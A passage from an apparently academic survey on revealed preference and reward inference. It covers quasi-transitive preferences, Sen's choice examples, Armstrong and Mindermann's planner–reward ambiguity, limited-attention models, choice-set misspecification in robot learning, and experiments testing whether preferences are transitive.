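The model can be wrong because the agent has no single reward. Suppose a freelancer cares about money and free time, and prefers one policy to another only if it provides more of both on average. This is the rule with several utility functions from the theory of quasi-transitive preferences, applied to policies. The freelancer's indifference is not transitive. If (2, 2) means two units of money and two of free time, the freelancer prefers (2, 2) to (1, 1) but is indifferent between (3, 0) and each of them.

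An observer will never discover this in a single environment. The freelancer may choose any undominated policy, meaning one that no other available policy beats on both money and free time. Every such policy is also optimal for some weighted sum of the two, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero.

This is because the freelancer can randomise. Tossing a coin between policies that yield (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives 1.5 of each on average, which beats (1, 1). The average amounts from the available policies therefore fill a convex region when plotted. We can draw a straight line through any undominated point on its edge, with the whole region on one side and every point that is better on both counts on the other. The slope of this line gives the weights that let an observer who assumes a single reward explain the choice perfectly.

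Two environments can reveal the problem. Suppose each offers two projects:

| Environment | Chosen project | Rejected project | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | 2*f* ≥ 3*m* |
| Autumn | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 2*m* ≥ 3*f* |

Here *m* is the weight on money and *f* the weight on free time. The spring choice requires *f* to be at least 1.5 times *m*, and the autumn choice requires *m* to be at least 1.5 times *f*. If neither weight can be negative, a weighted sum fits both choices only when both weights are zero, although neither chosen project is dominated.

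An observer who does not know that the freelancer likes money and free time could still find a single reward that fits both choices. If both weights are −1, the freelancer loses two units of reward rather than three each time, so both choices are optimal. The observer would conclude that the freelancer dislikes both money and free time. Seeing the freelancer choose (1, 1) over (0, 0) would rule this out, leaving only the zero weights.

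Softmax can hide the conflict, as it did with the coffee drinker when a menu was missing. Suppose the freelancer tosses a coin whenever neither project is better on both counts. Softmax then fits the even splits in spring and autumn with both weights at zero, but it also wrongly predicts an even split between (2, 2) and (1, 1).

With enough comparisons, an observer could identify more about the two rewards than about the utility functions of a general quasi-transitive preference, because total reward is linear. Consider again the shopper who values a loaf at ten pints by one standard and a pint at ten loaves by the other. This shopper strictly prefers to trade milk for a loaf only when giving up less than a tenth of a pint, and to trade bread for a pint only when giving up less than a tenth of a loaf. An observer who finds these two limits has identified both standards up to scale.

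As with other sets of utility functions, the observer still could not rule out further standards, such as one that values a loaf and a pint equally. The observer also could not find the two limits from single picks alone.

The methods that Rawat and Rust survey infer a single reward for each agent. Some allow rewards to differ between people, as Lee, Sudhir and Wang do for readers of serial fiction. If the spring and autumn choices came from two freelancers, such a model could explain them by giving one a strong taste for free time and the other a strong taste for money. It could not explain them as one person's stable preferences. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem, citing work that shows some tasks cannot be expressed as maximising a reward, but they assume that the agents they study maximise one.

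Revealed preference tests are better suited to finding such failures, because they check whether any reward fits before estimating one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 study of YouTube comments in which Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak used this approach. They tested whether people's behaviour was consistent with maximising a reward minus the cost of attention, and recovered both the reward and the cost. Like Afriat's theorem, the approach allows for the model being wrong. But it tests for a single reward, so a failure would not show whether the person has several rewards or departs from the model in some other way.

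### What each tradition can identify

The four approaches use different evidence and make different assumptions, so a stronger conclusion in one row of the table does not mean that row's method is better.

| Tradition | What the observer sees | Main assumptions | What the observer can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical revealed preference | Every acceptable option in some menus | Complete preference with transitive indifference | The preference, if chains of revealed preference connect all options; utility is then ordinally unique |
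| Quasi-transitive choice | Every acceptable option in some menus | Complete preference with transitive strict preference | The preference, if the menus include every pair; utility depends on the representation and is not cardinally unique in general |
| Continuity and monotonicity | Single picks from pairs or budgets | Small changes in the options can break any tie; further restrictions on the possible preferences | The preference, in the limit of ever more picks; utility is ordinally unique for weak orders and cardinally unique for expected utility |
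| Inverse reinforcement learning with softmax | How often the agent takes each action in each state | One reward; known transitions, discounting and noise | The reward up to one free number per state in one environment, or up to a constant in two sufficiently different ones |

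## Whether the menu and the decision rule are known

The results so far assume that the observer knows which options the person considered and how the person chose among them. The assumed rule is usually that the person picks the best option or, under softmax, picks better options more often. If either assumption is wrong, an observer with a complete record can still infer the wrong preference.

### The last apple

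Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) challenged the assumption about the decision rule. In his example, a host passes round a fruit basket after dinner. A polite guest takes nothing if the basket holds one apple, but takes that apple if the basket also holds another. The first choice implies that the guest prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, so the apple cannot be among the best options when a second one is added. These choices violate the weak axiom, and no complete preference rationalises them, even one with intransitive indifference.

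Yet the guest's behaviour makes sense, because they like apples but don't want to take the last one. Sen concluded that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something else about the person, such as their aims or manners. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes the choice because the visitor learns something about the host from it.

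In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added that it can matter who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may hope the host will show them to the most comfortable chair, but would not take it themselves. An observer who sees them sit elsewhere would wrongly conclude that they like the other chair better.

The usual reply is that the observer has described the options badly, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another. With the options redescribed, the guest has a coherent ranking. He prefers taking an apple and leaving another to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Sen agreed that people can maximise preferences over options described this fully. The worry is that an observer could make any pattern of choices look coherent by redescribing the options. If each option's description includes the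 whole menu, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict and no choice helps to predict another.

How many patterns of choice the theory can rule out depends on how freely the observer reinterprets the menu or the decision rule. Suppose a guest is offered baskets of one, two, three, four and five apples, and takes either one apple or nothing from each. There are 32 possible patterns.

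| How the observer describes taking an apple | Patterns that fit a strict preference |
|---|---|
| The same act for every basket | 2 |
| A different act only if the apple is the last | 4 |
| A different act for every basket | 32 |

The description that singles out the last apple still rules out 28 patterns, such as taking an apple from baskets of two and four but not three. The objection therefore applies to unlimited redescription, but not to a description that the observer fixes in advance. Sen's point still holds, because the observer needs outside knowledge to choose the description. For example, the guest's earlier choices do not show whether the guest avoids taking the last apple or the last piece of fruit, and this difference matters when the basket holds one apple and one pear.

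Redescription also makes some comparisons impossible to observe. A basket holds either one apple or several, so no menu offers both the last apple and an apple that leaves another. We can still infer the polite guest's preference between the two, because they prefer an apple that leaves another to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the last apple, and strict preference is transitive. But another guest might be indifferent between taking nothing and each kind of apple. If their indifference is not transitive, they might still prefer one kind to the other, and their choices from baskets could not show which.

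### Rewards and decision procedures

The polite guest chose what they thought best, but people also make mistakes. An observer who allows for mistakes has to infer both what a person wants and how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the economist W. E. Armstrong.) They call the decision procedure a planner, a function that turns a reward function into a policy.

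When the observer doesn't know the decision rule, any reward function fits the person's behavior, because the rule might ignore the reward. This is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observations cannot help. This ambiguity adds to the one covered in the previous section, which remains even when the observer knows the decision rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any deterministic policy. Take a student who always leaves the café for the library and then stays there:

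| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the student's actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the student does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the student does, 0 for anything else |

All three pairs predict the same behaviour but have different implications for a friend who wants to help. Under the first, nothing the friend does matters. Under the second, the student is already doing as well as possible, and under the third, the student would be better off doing anything else.

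The coffee drinker's choices allow a similar reversal. Suppose he prefers *c* to *a*, is indifferent between *b* and each of them, and always accepts the worst options on the menu. He would make the same choices from all seven menus as someone with the same indifferences who prefers *a* to *c* and accepts the best. Reversing both the preference and the decision rule never changes the choices.

A natural response is to look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. They argue that this does not help, for four reasons:

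1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum.
3. A realistic pair has to contain much more. For example, it must specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
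4. Reversing a realistic pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

The third step is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The other steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though a contrived language could give the realistic pair the shortest code. Counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem. Nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward is trivial.

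### Assumptions and other evidence

The argument seems right about what can be inferred from behaviour alone, but people rarely rely only on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

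The economists' premise that people choose the best available option is one of these. It rules out planners that ignore the reward or pursue the worst outcome, but a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the student does still fits. The premise also treats every mistake as something the person wanted. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that someone wanted to fail.

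Observers can assume less than this. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is promising to start from a planner close to softmax and then adjust it to fit someone with systematic biases. Knowing a single preference can also help. An observer who knows that the coffee drinker prefers *a* to *c* can rule out the reversed explanation. But a drinker who ignores his preferences could still have made the same choices, so the observer also needs an assumption about the planner.

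Another possibility is to look at how the decision was made. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. Suppose she follows one of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both can produce the same call, but we can tell from the code what she wants, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that.

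If Alice is human, an observer would have to interpret her brain states, which requires further assumptions. The observer could also ask her, but her answer is another action, and a planner that makes her lie would fit it too. Questions are useful only if we assume that people usually answer honestly.

### Options that people overlook

A person may not notice everything on the menu, even if they always pick the best option they notice. A person using a search engine might look only at the first page of results. If observers allow for inattention of any kind, every preference fits every record of single picks, because the person may have noticed only what they chose.

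Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, therefore restrict how attention can vary by assuming that removing an option a person overlooks does not change which other options that person notices. They call a pattern of attention that meets this condition an attention filter. The condition holds for someone who reads only the first page of results, since removing a result from the second page leaves the first unchanged. It also holds for someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting.

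Suppose a diner, who is never indifferent between two dishes, makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| soup, salad, pasta | soup |
| soup, salad | soup |
| salad, pasta | salad |
| soup, pasta | pasta |

The diner's choices from pairs form a cycle, so no transitive preference fits them if the diner notices every dish. With an attention filter, several rankings fit. The diner may like pasta best but overlook it whenever there is salad. Or the diner may like soup best, then salad, then pasta, and overlook soup only when the alternative is pasta.

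The diner prefers soup to salad in every explanation. Removing salad from the full menu changes the choice from soup to pasta, so the diner must have noticed the salad and chosen soup over it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, an observer can infer that someone prefers *x* to *y* if and only if removing *y* from some menu changes the choice from *x* to something else, or a chain of such comparisons leads from *x* to *y*.

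These inferences can contradict what the choices seem to show. In another of their examples, with groceries in place of letters, a shopper visits only a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. The supermarket always puts rice and beans there when it has them, and never puts oats in the same aisle as rice.

- With everything in stock, the shopper sees rice and beans and buys beans.
- When rice sells out, oats take its place, and the shopper buys oats.
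- When beans sell out too, tea takes their place, and the shopper buys tea.

The first change shows that the shopper prefers beans to rice, and the second that they prefer oats to beans. So they prefer oats to rice, although they never buy oats when the shop has rice.

Two reasonable theories of inattention can lead to different conclusions from the same four choices. On a crowded shelf, removing some products can make others easier to notice, which an attention filter does not allow. Lleras and colleagues studied this kind of choice overload in 2017. They assume that a person who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on any smaller menu that contains it. The diner who chose soup from all three dishes must then also have noticed it when the menu was soup and pasta. They chose pasta from that menu, so they prefer pasta to soup, but the observer can no longer tell whether they prefer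 soup to salad.

With only three options, an attention filter can explain all 24 possible ways of picking one option from each menu, so no choices could contradict the theory. With four options, some patterns do contradict it. For example, suppose someone picks *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}, *c* from {*a*, *c*}, *b* from {*a*, *b*, *d*} and *d* from {*b*, *d*}. The first two picks imply that they prefer *a* to *b*, and the other two imply the reverse. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) shows that for most models of this kind, the share of possible choice functions that the model can explain falls to zero as the number of options grows. A complete record of choices among many options is therefore a demanding test, but most records are far from complete.

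### A weak order that looks like intransitive indifference

Inattention can also produce the coffee drinker's choices. Suppose he finds all three cups equally good, so his preference is a weak order, but cup *c* is behind cup *a*, so he sees *c* only when *a* is not there.

| Menu | Cups he notices | Cups he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* |
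| *a*, *c* | *a* | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |

His attention meets the condition of Masatlioglu and colleagues, because removing *c* from a menu that contains *a* does not change which other cups he notices. He makes the same choices as a drinker who notices everything and has the three-cup preference. An observer who assumes full attention will conclude that he prefers *a* to *c* and that his indifference is intransitive. An observer who assumes a weak order and allows for inattention will conclude that he is indifferent among all three cups.

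If the observer allows for both intransitive indifference and inattention, the drinker could rank *a* and *c* in any way, just as when {*a*, *c*} was missing from the record. The observer learns no more about how the drinker ranks *a* and *c* from a menu on which he overlooks *c* than from a menu he never faced.

This construction works for every complete quasi-transitive preference on a finite set. Suppose someone is indifferent between all the options but notices only those that are best on the menu under the quasi-transitive preference. They accept everything they notice, so they make the same choices as someone who has that preference and notices every option.

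Their attention is also an attention filter, meaning that removing an option they overlook doesn't change which options they notice. Suppose they overlook *x*. Removing it could make them notice another option *y* only if *x* was the only option on the menu better than *y*. But they overlook *x* because some option *z* on the menu is better than *x*, and quasi-transitivity makes *z* better than *y* too. So they still overlook *y*.

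An observer who allows for both ties and attention filters therefore cannot infer any strict preference from choices that a quasi-transitive preference explains. Total indifference also explains those choices, but it need not be as plausible. It attributes all the information in the choices to the pattern of attention, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with zero reward attributes it all to the planner. This explanation is credible only if the observer has some independent reason to expect that pattern, such as the position of the cups. An experimenter can then test it by putting *c* in front of *a*. The drinker had overlooked *c* if he now accepts both, and he prefers *a* if he still rejects *c*.

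More detailed records can also help. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention experiments by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin that record, at each moment of a search, what a person would choose if they had to stop then. These successive choices show some of the options the person has already considered.

### Testing for inattention when menus are missing

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that the observer sees choices from every menu. Earlier researchers tested such theories on partial records by looking for a preference and a pattern of attention that fit the observed menus. de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, show that this method can accept choices that the theory cannot explain. With the options relabelled, their example has six menus:

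| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| *p*, *s* | *s* |
| *s*, *t* | *t* |
| *p*, *q*, *r* | *r* |
| *p*, *r*, *s* | *p* |
| *q*, *r*, *s* | *q* |
| *q*, *s*, *t* | *s* |

The ranking *p*, *r*, *s*, *q*, *t* passes the earlier test, with attention that satisfies the condition on these six menus. The trouble comes from {*q*, *r*}, which the person never faced:

1. Removing *r* from {*p*, *r*, *s*} changes the choice from *p* to *s*, so the person prefers *p* to *r*. In the same way, removing *q* from {*q*, *s*, *t*} shows that they prefer *s* to *q*.
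2. They chose *r* from {*p*, *q*, *r*} although *p* is better, so they overlooked *p*. Removing it would not change what they notice, so they would choose *r* from {*q*, *r*}.
3. They chose *q* from {*q*, *r*, *s*} although *s* is better, so they overlooked *s*. By the same reasoning, they would choose *q* from {*q*, *r*}.

The person cannot do both, so no complete choice function consistent with limited attention includes these six choices. Testing for a quasi-transitive preference avoids this problem, because any such preference that fits the observed menus also gives a best option on every other finite menu.

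De Clippel and Rozen's correct test compares pairs of menus. Suppose a person makes different choices from *S* and *T*, and both chosen options are on both menus. If they had overlooked every option that is on only one menu, they would have noticed the same options each time and made the same choice. So they must prefer their choice from *S* to some option only on *S*, or their choice from *T* to some option only on *T*. The choices fit limited attention if and only if some ranking meets this requirement for every such pair. In the example, the menus {*p*, *q*, *r*} and {*q*, *r*, *s*} require the person to prefer *r* to *p* or *q* to *s*, but they prefer *p* to *r* and *s* to *q*.

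The test is hard to compute because its condition contains an "or". De Clippel and Rozen prove that it is NP-hard, like the test for quasi-transitive preferences on arbitrary menus. It becomes easy if, whenever the choices from two menus conflict, the record also includes a choice from their overlap, which here would be {*q*, *r*}.

Their result also shows how much the observer loses by allowing for inattention. Two different pairs have at most one option in common, so choices from pairs alone are consistent with every strict ranking. If the person notices every option, however, choices from all pairs identify any complete preference that rationalises them.

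### Inattention in market data

Shoppers also ignore many of the goods they could afford. Demuynck and Seel (2018), in *Revealed Preference with Limited Consideration*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for purchases to fit a model in which people simplify their shopping by considering only some goods. Someone who buys only bread and milk must have considered both, so they turned down other affordable combinations of the two, but they may have ignored combinations that included cheese.

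The same conditions follow from a model in which people decide which goods to consider based on what they believe about prices, provided those beliefs are unrestricted. For example, someone who thinks cheese costs far too much will not consider it. Demuynck and Seel obtain stricter tests by limiting what people may believe, and apply these tests to data on household purchases.

Econometricians usually make further assumptions so that they can estimate preferences as well as test for them. In a 2008 study of the American personal computer market, Michelle Sovinsky Goeree allowed for advertising to influence which computers a buyer knew about. She estimated that prices were 19% above production costs. A model in which buyers knew about every computer on sale gave a markup about a quarter as large, because it overstated how much manufacturers competed for each buyer.

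Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl use a symmetry in demand to detect inattention. In standard models where people consider every product, a small rise in the price of product A affects demand for product B as much as the same rise in B's price affects demand for A. This symmetry can fail if a product's price also affects whether people notice it or look at alternatives, and the size of the failure gives information about attention.

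In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev use repeated purchases by the same households to recover both preferences and the sets of products that the households consider. This works if there are few possible sets or the purchase record is long. In data on breakfast cereals, they found that ignoring differences in these sets biased the estimates of preferences. These methods replace the assumption that people consider everything with weaker assumptions about attention, some of which an observer can test.

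### Rewards learned from the wrong menu

A robot that learns from people has to make the same kind of assumption. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have done. The robot can tell that something is wrong if the person does something that is not on the assumed menu, so the paper considers errors that the robot cannot detect this way.

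It distinguishes five kinds of error. The assumed menu may leave out options the person had, add options the person did not have, or do both. The best option for the person may be on both the actual and assumed menus or, if the assumed menu adds options, only on the assumed one.

The simulations used four grids of 400 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own menu. The robot used softmax and its assumed menu to infer how much the person cared about lava and route length, then planned its own route. Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real menu. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error.

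| Error in the assumed menu | Where the best option is | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | On both menus | 0.04 |
| Adds options | On both menus | −0.04 |
| Does both | On both menus | −0.001 |
| Adds options | Only on the assumed menu | 0.23 |
| Does both | Only on the assumed menu | 2.06 |

Most errors had little effect, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error. Regret can be negative because a wrong menu sometimes makes the robot more confident of the right answer. The first two averages mirror each other because swapping the real menu with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would make the same choice from either menu. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero in that case if both arrangements are equally likely.

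The most harmful errors occurred when the assumed menu left out some of the person's options and added others, and the best option was only on the assumed menu. Suppose all the routes the person considered are long and cross lava, so they demonstrate the least bad one. If the robot leaves out the person's worse routes and adds shorter ones with less lava, the demonstrated route becomes the worst on its assumed menu. The robot then concludes that the person likes long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The largest regret in this group was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the assumed menu only added options. The group's average regret is uncertain, at only about 1.6 standard errors above zero, because a few extreme trials account for much of it.

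Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large menu. This seems sensible when the main risk is that the robot will omit options the person had. It is worse advice when people overlook options, as the paper's opening example shows. A shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it, but the robot assumes that they also saw a cheaper, larger pack. The shopper's choice is the worst on the robot's menu, so the robot wrongly infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. This can happen because the shopper saw only one option. If they had chosen the best of at least two unequal options, adding options to the assumed menu could not have made their choice the worst on it.

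In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. Wrongly including that one route led to a regret of 0.67, well above the averages for most kinds of error.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small error in the model of human behaviour can in theory cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Under those conditions, a better model of what people notice leads to a better estimate of what they want.

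Freedman and colleagues also propose that robots learn to recognise implausible combinations of menu and choice, and ask the person what the options were. In the peanut example, the robot would only need to ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper pack.

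## Whether real choosers have quasi-transitive preferences

Quasi-transitivity requires only strict preference to be transitive. Experimenters have studied strict preference more closely than indifference, because most make people pick exactly one option.

### Cycles between gambles

People who miss small differences may have intransitive indifference, but they may also have cyclical strict preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants differ by more than one unit of intelligence, the employer takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. With names in place of his letters, the applicants are:

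| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Cleo because of experience, but prefers Cleo to Ana because of intelligence. An employer who cared only about intelligence would prefer Cleo to Ana but be indifferent between Ana and Ben and between Ben and Cleo, which is the three-cup preference. Also considering experience turns both ties into strict preferences and completes the cycle.

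Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between five gambles. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble had a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 for *e*. Cards showed each chance of winning as a sector of a disc, not as a number. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose *e* over *a* because its chance of winning was clearly better.

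Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of gambles, and they could not say they were indifferent. One participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time.

Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, also chooses *x* over *z* at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated this condition, five of them significantly at the 5% level. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

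Tversky wanted to know only whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, and he selected people who seemed likely to form them, so his results do not show how common cycles are. People could also show this pattern without having cyclical preferences. Someone with a quasi-transitive preference could be indifferent between neighbouring gambles, prefer *e* to *a*, and use the prize only to break ties.

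### Transitive preferences that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that Tversky's data show intransitive preferences at all. They give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week. She prefers the alumni centre to the library on two thirds of occasions, the library to the coffee shop on two thirds, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre on two thirds. These frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the adviser always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught:

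| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Her ranking is transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the rankings from different days. Condorcet's voting paradox works the same way, with three voters who hold these rankings producing a cyclical majority.

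Changing preferences cannot explain every set of frequencies. Suppose another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. Then she must have both preferences at least 80% of the time, and on those occasions transitivity puts the alumni centre above the coffee shop. If she chooses the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings fits. In general, if *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, then

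*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

With up to five options and forced choices, the frequencies fit a mixture of strict rankings exactly when they satisfy these triangle inequalities for every three options.

In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had choice frequencies that violated some of the inequalities, but only one participant's violations were too large for chance to explain easily. Regenwetter and colleagues also cite a 1985 reanalysis in which Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test and found only one significant violation even of weak stochastic transitivity.

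Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. It used an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set of gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each set contained five gambles, and each participant again chose from every pair 20 times. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same person, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. In simulations where the inequalities were violated, the test detected this 77% of the time, so it probably would not have missed widespread cycles.

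### What the triangle inequalities imply for indifference

These results say more about quasi-transitivity than about full transitivity. Suppose someone has one fixed, complete preference and tosses a fair coin whenever two options are equally good. Each choice probability is then 0, 1/2 or 1, and the triangle inequalities hold exactly when the preference is quasi-transitive:

1. If the preference is not quasi-transitive, there are options with *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z* but not *x* ≻ *z*. The first two probabilities are 1 and the third is at most 1/2, which violates the inequality.
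2. If it is quasi-transitive, two probabilities of 1 imply that the third is also 1. The only other way to violate the inequality is for one of the first two to be 1, the other 1/2 and the third 0. This would happen if, for example, *x* ≻ *y*, *y* ∼ *z* and *z* ≻ *x*. But *z* ≻ *x* and *x* ≻ *y* imply *z* ≻ *y*, which contradicts *y* ∼ *z*. The other case fails for the same reason.

The coffee drinker therefore passes the test if he chooses each of two neighbouring cups half the time, even though his indifference is not transitive. Someone who ranks the cups *b*, *a*, *c* on half the days and *a*, *c*, *b* on the other half would produce the same choice frequencies.

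The drinker violates weak stochastic transitivity because he chooses *c* over *b* half the time and *b* over *a* half the time, but never *c* over *a*. If he chooses 20 times from each pair, there is a 17% chance that his majority choices form a cycle. Some apparent cycles in experiments like Tversky's may therefore come from intransitive indifference.

An observer can tell the drinker from the person with changing rankings by comparing choices made close together. If the rankings change only from day to day, that person's choices never form a cycle within a day. The drinker tosses a new coin for each tie, so his choices from the three pairs form a cycle on a quarter of days. The triangle inequalities use only the overall frequencies, so they can't distinguish the two people.

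### Cycles that survive better tests

In *Testing Transitivity*, Birnbaum (2021) did look at patterns of choice within a session, giving 22 people the same choices between lotteries twice in each of 30 sessions. If someone answers the same question differently within a session, the model he used can treat the difference as error. The drinker's coin tosses would rarely produce the same cycle twice in a session, so this design can distinguish them from a stable cyclical preference. Most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

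Birnbaum took his design from an experiment that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna built to produce cycles. The idea is that people may choose whichever lottery is more likely to pay more than the other. Suppose each of these lotteries pays one of three prizes with equal probability:

- lottery 1 pays £2, £6 or £7;
- lottery 2 pays £1, £5 or £9;
- lottery 3 pays £3, £4 or £8.

Three lotteries can each pay £5 on average while lottery 1 has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than lottery 2, lottery 2 has the same chance of paying more than lottery 3, and lottery 3 has the same chance of paying more than lottery 1. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) reports that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference over lotteries of this kind.

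Rare cycles do not prove that preferences are stable either, because random choices often avoid cycles. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options avoids a cycle three quarters of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that other random procedures also produce transitive choices with fairly high probability.

The evidence supports treating strict preference as approximately transitive for most people and most gambles, but an observer can't safely assume that it is transitive for any given person. The assumption is least safe when people are likely to compare the options one attribute or one prize at a time.

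### When people can say they are indifferent

In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) later let people answer "indifferent" when comparing two gambles. The experiment used three sets of five gambles and presented every pair 45 times, according to R Documentation's *regenwetter2012*. They found that the answers were consistent with weak orders that vary from one occasion to the next.

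This is evidence against intransitive indifference, at least in its simplest form. If the coffee drinker always answered "indifferent" for *a* and *b* and for *b* and *c*, a mixture of weak orders would imply the same answer for *a* and *c*. But he always prefers *a* to *c*, so the mixture could not fit his answers.

But the test is much weaker for someone who reports indifference less often. Suppose a drinker sometimes notices the difference between neighbouring cups, and so says "indifferent" only half the time for each pair. An equal mixture of two weak orders gives the same frequencies. In one, *a* and *b* are tied above *c*, and in the other, *b* and *c* are tied below *a*. So the result shows that intransitive indifference isn't needed to explain these choices, but it doesn't rule out that some people have it.

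*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* gives a more direct count of violations. The study asked 94 students which of two motives was more important to them, or whether both were equally important. For any three types of motive, 27 patterns of answers are possible, of which the study classes 13 as transitive and 14 as intransitive. About 60% of the students gave no intransitive patterns, and the average rate of violation was 4%.

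Only eight of the 14 intransitive patterns violate quasi-transitivity. The other six have two ties and one strict preference, like the three-cup preference. The students therefore violated quasi-transitivity at most 4% of the time on average, compared with 30% for someone who answered at random. But the students were judging importance and did not have to act on their judgements.

Few experiments compare different models of indifference on the same data. In *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) let people report indifference and use their choices to compare weak orders with lexicographic semiorders, the kind of rule Tversky's employer follows. Lexicographic semiorders can contain strict cycles, so this does not compare weak orders with quasi-transitive preferences. *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval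 Order Preferences* (2011) comes closer because it concerns Luce's semiorders and Fishburn's interval orders.

### Naming every acceptable option

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 participants accept as many options as they liked. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Participants chose from all 50 possible menus of two, three or four options.

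At the end, a randomly selected menu determined each participant's reward. Those who had accepted only some of its options picked one, and lost half of a £2.40 payment if they picked one they had rejected. Those who had accepted all of them received one at random. Participants therefore had a reason not to accept options they liked less. But an indifferent participant lost nothing by accepting only one option, so the experiment may have missed some indifference.

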